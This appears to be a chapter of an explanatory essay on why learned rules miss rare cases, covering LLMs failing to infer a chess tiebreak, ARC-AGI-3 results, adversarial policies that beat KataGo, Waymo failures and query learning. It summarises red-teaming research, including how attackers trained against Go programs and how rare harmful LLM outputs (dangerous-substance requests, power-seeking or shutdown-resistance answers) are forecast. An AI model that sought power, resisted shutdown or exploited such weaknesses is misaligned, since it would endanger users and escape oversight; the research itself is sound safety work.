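### Giving examples and stating the rule

He tried several ways to teach the tiebreak to a model that had the incomplete description. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4-mini (small) and GPT-5.4 (large). Results with no model named are for the small one.

| Added to the incomplete description | Examples of the tiebreak | Recorded moves reproduced | Rule in the program? | Win rate |
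|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games only | 0 | 100% | no | 28% |
| Skilled games | about 2 | 99.96% | no | 28% |
| Games by its own programs, over three rounds | 3 to 11 | 99.4–99.7% in two rounds, 0% in one | no | 28–42% |
| Real examples chosen to show the rule | 54 | 95.9% for both | no | 35% small, 42% large |
| Artificial examples | 120 | 91.6% small, 0.4% large | no | 35% small, 5% large |
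| The rule in words, with examples | 120 | 100% | yes | 53% |

When the description stated the tiebreak, the model's first program was correct, so writing the code wasn't the difficulty. Aguilar Martín also constructed artificial examples from positions that real play can't reach. With these examples, the large model's program no longer worked even for ordinary moves.

Each condition had only one run per model, and most of the win rates come from 40 games. A measured 28% could mean a true rate anywhere from 16% to 43%, so we can conclude little from the differences between the failed attempts. The programs themselves are better evidence, and none of those written from the incomplete description included the tiebreak.

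A larger experiment by Aguilar Martín doesn't show what the models can infer, because his software almost never gave them the tiebreak rule in a readable form. He ran the two models 120 times with the incomplete description, starting from 40, 120 or 200 random games and adding new ones at each revision. All 120 programs lacked the tiebreak, although a sample of 200 games lacks an example of it only 0.6% of the time. When he checked the software, he found that the prompt showed only the first 30 recorded moves, too few for any game to reach move 100. The error messages cut each line off after 200 characters and left out the correct result.

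He made the test much fairer by correcting the error messages to show who should have won, then repeated the hardest condition 12 times. None of the 12 programs included the tiebreak. In nine of them, the model had fixed everything else and reproduced about 99.9% of the moves.

A preference for simple rules doesn't seem to explain the failure. A learner that counted bits, as in the en passant calculation, would probably have added the tiebreak well before the fifty-fourth example. The models may instead have given more weight to the description than to the data. In a small trial with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the model identified the mismatched results but concluded that calling such a game a draw already matched the specification. If the models read the description that way, they had to overrule it to fit the examples, which is harder than filling a gap. An experiment could distinguish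 between the two explanations by telling the model that the description might be incomplete.

Claude Sonnet missed the rule in both of its runs, and Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, missed it in all three. So the failure isn't limited to OpenAI's models, but five runs are too few to show that it is general.

### Rules that the models did infer

A month later, Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, reported that the same two GPT-5.4 models could infer some missing rules from examples. In one experiment, a cart moves along a line until it hits a wall and stops. In another, a pendulum has a stop at a certain angle. The description given to the model leaves out the wall or the stop, and the model has to infer it from records of random movement.

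When the records contained at least one collision, the models wrote exactly the right rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the records contained no collisions, every program passed without the rule. The search algorithm then drove the cart towards a large reward on the far side of the wall, and the cart stayed pinned against it for the rest of the run.

Four of the six failed programs included the pendulum's correct stop and a second stop that doesn't exist. The models had placed the second stop where their samples had no data and where, by the no-free-lunch argument, a learner has to guess. When Aguilar Martín tested the four programs again on fresh random runs, three still passed because none of those runs reached the invented stop. He found the error in all four only by checking a dense grid of positions.

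The models did much worse on a rule under which an object moves freely on a plane until it enters a disc or a square, where it freezes. In 156 attempts with examples of freezing, they never recovered the region. They often wrote a rule that froze the object everywhere beyond a straight line.

Aguilar Martín then gave the larger model hints about the disc. The model found the exact radius in all 20 attempts when it was told that the region was a disc and where the centre was, but it failed in all 20 when it was told only that the region was a disc. A standard formula for fitting a circle to points found both the centre and the radius in 12 of those 20 samples, so at least those 12 contained enough data.

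These results show that the models can infer a missing rule when it amounts to a single threshold, so the earlier conclusion that they only translate rules they are given was too broad. The tiebreak may be more like the disc because it combines a move count with a comparison of pieces, but he didn't test that directly.

Newer models can also infer the rules of games in ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzles in which players have to discover both the rules and the goal. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, used its 25 public games to test agents that write and run code. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting, an agent that only had to keep a written description of the game completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. An agent that also had to maintain a program and check it against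 everything it had observed completed every level both at that setting and at a lower one.

This is strong evidence that current models can learn unstated rules, but it doesn't repeat the tiebreak test. Rodionov's agents chose their own actions, so they could try things out instead of waiting for a rule to appear. They were also given no description that could contradict what they saw. And finishing the levels requires knowing only the rules that matter along the way. Rodionov likewise notes that a program that matches past observations may still be wrong in situations the agent hasn't seen.

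An earlier agent, described in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), also simplified its program. In the later study, adding prompts to simplify raised the score in three of the four combinations of model and effort and lowered it in the weakest combination.

When recordings of a game show a rare rule in use, choosing examples carefully may help a model infer it. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had models write programs for four Atari games from selected moments of recorded play. Most moments repeat ordinary movement, so the researchers favoured those in which objects appeared, vanished or touched. For one game, they made sure to include rare features such as ropes and conveyor belts.

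### Changing the test games

The simplest improvement is to test a program on games that its author hasn't seen. In his second study, Aguilar Martín took 650 programs that had passed on their own samples and tested them on new samples of the same size. Forty failed. If a program lacks a rule because n training games missed it, it survives m new test games with probability (1 − r)^m. The chance that both samples miss the rule is

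(1 − r)^(n+m).

For the tiebreak, 40 more random games reduce the chance from 36% to 13%. But a single sample of 80 games would also give 13%, because the new games come from the same source.

Games between skilled players are more useful than random games because they reach the positions that matter. Aguilar Martín's first study showed this with Beacon, a game he built for the purpose. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1, and makes eight moves. Each move offers two options, one safe and one that loses at once, and the player's type determines which is safe. Players who survive then guess each other's type, which they can work out from the moves. Skilled players always reach the guessing stage, but two random players reach it on average only once in 65,536 games.

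He wrote a program that was correct except that it reversed the opponent's type in the final round. He checked its answers 8,156 times across 2,000 random games and found no errors. The program then lost all 1,200 games against an opponent with the correct program, although two correct programs always draw. When he replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a skilled one, the program made four errors and failed the test.

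One skilled game is enough in Beacon because every skilled game reaches the final round. Other games may need more skilled samples. If the tiebreak decided a quarter of skilled games, the chance of a sample containing no tiebreak would be 75% with one skilled game and 6% with ten, compared with 36% with 40 random games.

There is also a general guarantee that doesn't depend on naming a rule in advance. Suppose each of n test games has a probability λ of being a skilled one, and the program is finished before anyone draws them. By the rule of three, if the program passes, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about

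3/(λn)

of skilled games would reveal an error. With 40 games and λ = ½, the limit is 15%. That is still a large share, and the guarantee covers only the kind of skilled player used in the test. The other half of the games remain useful because random players make moves that this player would avoid.

Aguilar Martín produced the skilled game with a search algorithm that used the true rules. Someone without a correct program would need records of games between good players instead. The incomplete program could play against itself, but it may avoid the positions it gets wrong, and someone would still have to supply the correct results.

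The test also has to compare the right things. In a version of tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín hid the centre square from both players but left this out of the description. The resulting program reproduced every move, but was right only 2% of the time about what a player could see. The test compared only moves, so no choice of games would have exposed the error.

A test that exposes a missing rule doesn't teach the model that rule. Adding skilled games lowered the tiebreak program's score from 100% to 99.96%, enough to reject the program. The model still didn't work out the rule, so somebody had to look at the failed moves and write it down.

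## Why do rare gaps cause more harm than their frequency suggests?

An error rate counts every wrong answer once, but people who rely on a learned rule rarely mind all mistakes equally. Cost-weighted error takes this into account. If p(x) is the probability of case x in deployment and c(x) is the cost of getting it wrong, then

cost-weighted error(g) = Σ p(x) c(x), over all cases x where g(x) ≠ f(x).

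If every mistake costs 1, this is the ordinary error. Over N uses, the expected total loss is N times the cost-weighted error.

Suppose a program rules on disputed moves in online chess tournaments and is right 99.9% of the time. Out of a million rulings, 1,000 are wrong. In 990 of these, the players lose a minute, which the organisers count as one point of harm. In the other ten, the program rejects a legal promotion to a bishop and a player loses the game, which they count as 1,000 points. The delays add up to 990 points and the lost games to 10,000, so ten rulings in a million cause 91% of the harm. A second program that makes twice as many mistakes, all of them delays, is only 99.8% accurate but causes 2,000 points of harm instead of 10,990.

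Each quantity in the formula can make a rare gap more harmful than its frequency in the sample suggests. An opponent who looks for the gap raises p(x), and heavy use raises N. Rare cases also often have a high c(x), because people work hard to keep dangerous situations rare. Aguilar Martín's tiebreak was a mild example of a raised p(x), since skilled players reached it more often than random players did, though they weren't trying to exploit it.

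### An opponent who looks for the gap

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling all of its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, learned the game by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker trained against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak ones, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

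The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then blocked this tactic with a hand-written rule and trained another attacker, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

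More calculation helps KataGo only a little against the ring attacker. At 4,096 visits (roughly the number of positions it examines before each move), KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker plays badly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

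KataGo's developer, David Wu, blames a lack of examples. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, he estimates that large rings of this kind, in groups that aren't already safe, occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. He suspects that the network counts liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. That works for a chain or a branching group, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round, so the network counts the same liberties more than once. The faulty method would still be right in more than 99.9% of games, so training would do little to correct it.

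Wu's evidence is that the misjudgement often disappears when he edits the position to break the ring but leaves the rest of the fight intact. His explanation also depended on KataGo's convolutional design, in which each point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that part in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which lacks this restriction. The program also lost to ring attacks, so the convolutional design can't be the whole cause. The shortage of examples remains a plausible cause.

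If Wu's estimate is right, the attacker took a situation that arises in under 0.1% of games and made it happen in nearly all of them. A bound based on how much more common a case becomes would have to allow for an almost thousandfold increase. Random testing would have given little warning, and years of use by professionals and enthusiasts had given little either.

Self-play can also hide such a gap, because both sides have it. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares the results of self-play with perfect play and counts positions that a player should have lost but went on to win. A network trained on such a result learns to rate a losing position as good.

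### Attempts to close the gap in Go

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 search visits. But Wang and colleagues report that after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

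Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later networks, along with two others. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other was the vision transformer. New attackers beat all three:

| Defence | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 91% | 512 |
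| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | Ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker from the last round | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. Defending against a known attack also took little computing power, and over the nine rounds the attackers used 18 times as much as the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a much larger collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if someone finds a way to produce them with less computing power.

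The "gift" attack exploits a rule that rarely matters. Superko forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position on the board. In this attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but superko forbids the recapture and one of the opponent's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo trained with superko and never breaks it, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids, but it hasn't learned when the rule decides the game. Wu notes in a comment on *Beyond the board* that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when he switches to a different version of the rule. The same arrangement of stones is common and usually harmless, so he thinks the network overgeneralised from the harmless cases.

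*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, which lowered the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. However, the test used 24 existing games by the original attacker, and Tseng and colleagues' defences also did well until somebody trained a new attacker. By September 2026, KataGo's public training run had moved to transformer networks. The vision transformer's defeats give little reason to expect that change alone to remove the weakness.

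Go programs are an extreme case because their opponents are trying to beat them and can practise against a copy. But the chess network trained on Lichess games had a similar weakness. It failed far more often against Balogh and Jelasity's attack than against a random opponent.

### Heavy use makes rare events routine

Suppose a language model does something harmful once in ten million queries. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of catching it, and even a test of a million queries has less than a 10% chance. At the same rate, a deployment of a billion queries would produce about 100 occurrences, and the chance of none is effectively zero (about e^(−100)). If a single occurrence would be a disaster, the developer needs to know the probability of at least one occurrence across the whole deployment, not just the rate per query.

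Counting failures in a small test can't provide that figure, because the count will almost certainly be zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer. A model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe answer might produce a harmful one in 0.01% of attempts. They can measure this chance even when the harmful answer never appears. For a specific answer, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word or part of a word. For a broader kind of answer, they sample many responses and count how many are of that kind.

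The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n exceeds, and convert it back to a probability.

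Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, justifies the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the line is approximately straight.

Suppose, for illustration, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the query is ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will reach 10⁻², or 1%, and one in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹, or 10%. A developer could therefore test 1,000 queries, see nothing go wrong, and still predict that someone who sends 100,000 will probably find one that elicits the behavior about 10% of the time.

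Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on Anthropic models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones, because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

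The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a logarithmic scale). The method did better at forecasting how often a query would pass a given danger level, with an average error of a factor of six or seven. It also worked for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, though a model's answers may not match its behaviour.

These results cover deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test. Forecasting a query that turns up once in ten million from a test of 1,000 would mean extending the line ten times further. The developer also has to name the behaviour in advance and draw the test queries from the same source as the real ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, which would break the second condition. Someone who searches for a bad query, as the Go attackers searched for bad positions,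 can find it much sooner than a forecast based on random queries predicts.

### Test miles and the curse of rarity

For self-driving cars, the rare cases that matter most are crashes in which somebody dies. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, took the US rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and asked how far a self-driving fleet would have to go to demonstrate that its own rate was no higher. If nobody dies during the test, the rule of three gives the answer for 95% confidence:

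3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require nearly 100 recorded deaths, which at the human rate would take the fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

Fleets have since grown. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Waymo in October 2025, it estimated that the company's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, driving 275 million miles would take about two years and eight months, but 8.8 billion would still take about 85 years. Both calculations assume that the death rate stays the same, although the company keeps changing the software.

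Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that the same problem affects how the cars learn, and call it the root cause of the difficulty in making them safe. Dangerous events are rare, so most miles of data contain almost no information about danger. These events can also differ in many ways, such as the positions and speeds of everyone on the road.

They compare this to detecting a rare disease. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the disease, and a test catches 99% of those who have it but wrongly flags 1% of those who don't. Among a million people, it will correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999, so only about 1% of the people it flags are ill. A car that brakes for anything that might be an emergency will likewise brake mostly for false alarms, and sudden braking for no reason is itself dangerous. Making the car less sensitive reduces false alarms but may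 cause it to miss real emergencies.

### School buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was a software rule against blocking priority vehicles, a category that includes school buses. A car would stop or slow down for a bus, determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on before the bus had switched off its signals.

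The rule against blocking was already in the software, but it didn't cause this problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars recognised the bus and began to obey the school bus rule, but the change let the rule against blocking override it. So the cause wasn't a lack of experience with school buses. If anything was missing, it was a test of the new release that covered both rules at once.

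Waymo changed the software in November and announced a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Its cars drove two million miles a week, so they received roughly one citation per 1.5 million miles between mid-September, when most of them got the faulty release, and mid-November. Police don't see every violation, so the violation rate was probably higher, but few test drives would have been long enough to reveal the fault.

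The Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including one on 1 December, after Waymo had updated its software, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Waymo considered its changes sufficient and refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

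A later incident had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus's signals were on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The agency's investigation was still open in March 2026.

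### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars already had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

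But a car sometimes needed a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its operations, and they had worked during smaller outages. This time so many cars needed confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of them waited in the road. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, adds that robotaxis were blocking one another, so the order in which remote workers freed them may have mattered, which a system that treats each car separately can't plan for.

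Waymo lacked experience of many dark signals at once. A small remote team can handle confirmation requests when they are rare and independent, but a power cut makes them arrive together. Testing one car at one dark junction, however often, wouldn't have revealed the problem. Waymo paused its service during the outage and later began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less hesitation.

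### Overall crash rates

Despite these failures, the cars have a better record on serious crashes than human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), a team at Waymo, compared the cars' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human crash rates in the same areas. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused suspected serious injuries or deaths, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Because serious injuries do so much harm, this comparison comes closer to cost-weighted error than a count of traffic violations does. On this evidence, any remaining gaps in the software did far less harm than human mistakes would have done over the same distance.

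Still, 56.7 million miles is only about a fifth of the distance without a death in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, so it is too short to show much about deaths alone. Those miles were also all driven before the August 2025 software release, which introduced a fault. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but none of that driving could have revealed the fault.

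## Can a learner go and find the cases it has missed?

A learner who only watches Lichess games needs to see about 6,400 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a pawn promoted to a bishop. The learner could instead ask a player one question, "Could that pawn become a bishop?" But asking works only if the learner thinks of the question and finds someone who knows the answer. Every method of seeking out missed cases has similar conditions.

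### Two kinds of question

Servedio notes that Valiant's 1984 paper already considered sources of information other than random examples. In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), Dana Angluin studied what a learner can achieve by asking questions. Two kinds of question have become standard. In a *membership query*, the learner picks a case and gets the right answer for it, such as whether a player may castle in this position. In an *equivalence query*, the learner submits its whole rule and either is told that the rule is right everywhere or receives a counterexample, which is a case the rule gets wrong. *Agnostic Membership Query Learning with Nontrivial Savings* (2023) defines success in this setting as a hypothesis that agrees with the target on every case, so there is no error tolerance ε.

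Membership queries can settle questions that watching can't. A watcher who can't decide between the narrow, true and broad rules for castling needs to ask only whether a player may castle on the queen's side and whether the king may pass through check. The watcher could never learn the second answer from legal games, however many there were.

An equivalence query can also expose mistakes that the learner doesn't suspect. People who write chess programs use a limited version of it: they have the program count every possible sequence of legal moves from the starting position, up to a certain length, and compare the total with a published one. A program without the en passant rule gets the right totals for one to four moves. Its total for five moves is 258 below the correct figure of 4,865,609, because en passant is first possible on the fifth move. Castling is first possible on the seventh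 move and promotion on the ninth, when there are about 2.4 trillion sequences to count. The published totals exist only because other people had already written correct programs.

Physicists have no such totals. An experiment amounts to a membership query, but nobody can look over a finished theory and find where it fails.

Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner allowed to ask both kinds of question can find the rules of any regular language exactly, in a reasonable amount of time. This seems out of reach for a learner that only receives random strings, because learning regular languages efficiently from them would break widely used codes, as described earlier.

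### Random tests in place of a checker

Few learners have access to someone who can check a whole rule, so the usual substitute is to try the rule on random cases until it fails. *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (2018) gives the number of cases that stand in for the learner's i-th equivalence query:

(1/ε)(i + ln(1/δ)), rounded up.

Suppose the learner tests its i-th rule on (i + ln(1/δ))/ε randomly drawn cases, rounded up. A rule with an error above ε then passes every test with a probability below e^(−i)δ. These probabilities add up to less than 0.6δ, so the chance of ever accepting such a rule stays below that level however often the learner revises. For ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the first check takes 113 cases and the tenth takes 293.

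Random tests bring back the allowed error ε, so the learner no longer ends up with a rule that is right everywhere. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) states the general theorem that anything efficiently learnable exactly with both kinds of query is also efficiently PAC learnable with random examples and membership queries. Suppose each test is a whole Lichess game. If the watcher's rules lack promotion to a bishop, they still pass the first check of 113 games about 95% of the time. To make such a pass unlikely, ε has to be below one in 2,121, and the first check then takes about 11,900 games.

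### The combination lock

Without the checker, a learner that asks about one case after another can take impractically long to find one it has missed. The standard example is a machine with two buttons that behaves normally unless somebody presses one exact sequence of k buttons. Each failed attempt rules out only one of the 2^k possible sequences, so the learner may need as many as 2^k attempts, and about half that on average. If an attempt takes one second, trying every sequence takes 12 days for k = 20, 34 years for k = 30 and about 35,000 years for k = 40.

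The machine is simple. It only has to track how much of the sequence the user has entered correctly, so a lock with 40 steps needs about 40 internal states. It is hard to learn only because it gives no sign of progress. If the lock clicked after each correct button, the learner could work out one step at a time and open it in about 40 attempts.

A single equivalence query reveals the silent lock's combination. The learner submits the rule "this machine never does anything unusual", and the only counterexample is the combination. For k = 20, 113 random sequences have about a 0.01% chance of including the combination, so random tests are useless as a replacement for the query. A learner that misses the combination still succeeds by the PAC standard, because its rule is wrong about fewer than one case in a million.

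Aguilar Martín's game Beacon was a lock of this type. Players who choose at random almost never get through its 16 choices, while skilled players know what each choice does.

### What a teacher can do

A teacher who knows the combination can demonstrate it once. In general, a helpful teacher picks examples that eliminate as many wrong candidates as possible, so the learner may need very few.

The earlier calculation for castling, with 30 yes-or-no features and 206 trillion candidate rules, called for 752 random examples to get the error down to 5%. Suppose six of those features are the conditions for castling, such as that the king hasn't moved and isn't in check. A teacher first shows two legal castling moves that differ in all 24 other features, so the learner can tell that none of those matter. The teacher then shows six illegal attempts, each breaking only one condition, and a different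 one each time. Those eight examples rule out every candidate except the correct rule, so the error is zero instead of 5%.

The teacher has to know both the rule and which candidate rules the pupil is considering. For example, a pupil might suspect that castling is illegal on Sundays, which the eight examples do not rule out.

A teacher can also show that a machine has a secret combination with one example, but showing by examples that it has none takes all 2^k sequences, because any sequence left out could be the exception. A teacher who could say "there are no exceptions" would save the pupil a great deal of time.

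### Exploring unfamiliar games

A learner with no teacher and nobody to ask may still be able to act and see what happens. The best current evidence on how well AI systems do this comes from ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games with unstated rules and goals mentioned earlier. A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including undoing a move and clicking on a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

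The score depends on how many actions the player takes on each level, compared with a good human result:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)².

The ratio can't exceed 1.15. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An agent that tries things at random therefore earns almost nothing, even when it eventually succeeds.

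When the games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The best verified result in July was 7.78%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The September scores below are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores are from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Reported | Model | Standard setup | With the provider's adapter |
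|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

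*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the software around the model for the September result, which seems only half right. Some software of this kind contains hints about particular games. The foundation describes one version that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. But keeping a model's earlier reasoning adds no information about the rules. A learner without a record of which guesses have failed will test them again, and every repeated test uses up actions.

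The better systems record what they find explicitly. GPT-6 Astra wrote game mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and check it against everything observed so far. With this method, they scored about 99% on the easier public games, partly because they replayed low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the higher score. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes agents that test a guess with a short series of actions, then record it as a confirmed rule or a ruled-out hypothesis. These agents scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard with an open model and a single graphics card.

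These scores are strong evidence that current models can discover unstated rules by acting. However, the foundation's selection process favours rules that people can find. It kept a game only if at least two of ten people solved every level on their first encounter, and it aimed for sessions of about 20 minutes. It also rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries. A typical level is therefore very hard to win by pressing buttons at random, but gives many clues to someone who watches what each action does. If a rule came into play only after one long sequence of actions that gave no clues, the human testers would have been stumped and the game would have been left out.

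### Looking for evidence against a guess

A learner that can choose its own tests may still choose uninformative ones. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples, each of which he marked as fitting or not. Many people guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8-10-12, then 20-22-24. Both fitted, and they announced their guess with confidence. Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so trying 1-2-3 would have shown them that their guess was too narrow.

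Confirmation bias is the habit of choosing tests that agree with one's current guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures it by the ratio of tests that contradict the guess to tests that agree with it. In Wason's study, people with a higher ratio found the rule sooner and more often. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) gave language models similar games and found that a higher share of agreeing tests strongly predicted failure.

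Later critics of Wason pointed out that testing a case that fits the guess can be useful, depending on how the guess is wrong. If the guess is too broad, trying cases that it accepts can reveal the error. For example, a chess learner who believes that castling through check is legal will discover the mistake by trying it. But a learner whose guess is too narrow, such as one who believes that castling is possible only on the king's side, has to try a move that the guess forbids. A learner who doesn't know which way the guess is wrong needs both kinds of test, and Wason's subjects mostly tried cases that fit their guesses.

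Language models have other weaknesses as explorers. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) had agents work out simple equations by changing the inputs. Without guidance, they often changed several inputs at once, so they couldn't tell which one mattered. They also settled on a guess early and treated new results as support for it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) placed task solutions where agents would come across them. On a set of programming tasks, when agents came across the solution but didn't use it, they failed to mention it in their reasoning more than 96% of the time. The paper's checks suggest that these agents didn't recognize the solution as relevant, rather than suspecting a trap.

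One countermeasure is to write down predictions before the test. In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent records what each rival hypothesis predicts, then runs an experiment on which the predictions differ. A single result can support one hypothesis and refute the rest, and the agent can't reinterpret it afterwards because the record of predictions is permanent. This helps only with hypotheses the agent has thought of. For example, someone who never imagines that a pawn could capture the piece beside it won't design an experiment to test that.

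### Collecting cases from the learner's own play

A learner that copies an expert has a particular kind of biased sample, because it sees only the situations that experts get into. Suppose a pupil imitates a chess master and, in positions from the master's games, makes a mistake on one move in 1,000. The first mistake may lead to a position that the master would never have reached, where the pupil has no examples to go by. In the worst case, every later move is wrong too. Over 100 moves, the expected number of mistakes is then about

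0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) ≈ 5,

instead of the 0.1 that the error rate suggests. If the game is twice as long, the figure is about four times as high.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to prevent this. The pupil plays, and the master then gives the right move for each position that came up. The pupil adds these answers to the earlier examples, trains again on all of them, and plays again. After enough rounds, the error rate applies to the positions that the pupil actually gets into. If it is again one in 1,000, the expected number of mistakes over 100 moves is 0.1.

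The guarantee requires that the master be available throughout and that some candidate do well on the collected positions. It covers only the situations that the pupil's own play leads to. An opponent who steers the game elsewhere, like the attackers that defeated the chess networks, can still find positions that never came up in any round.

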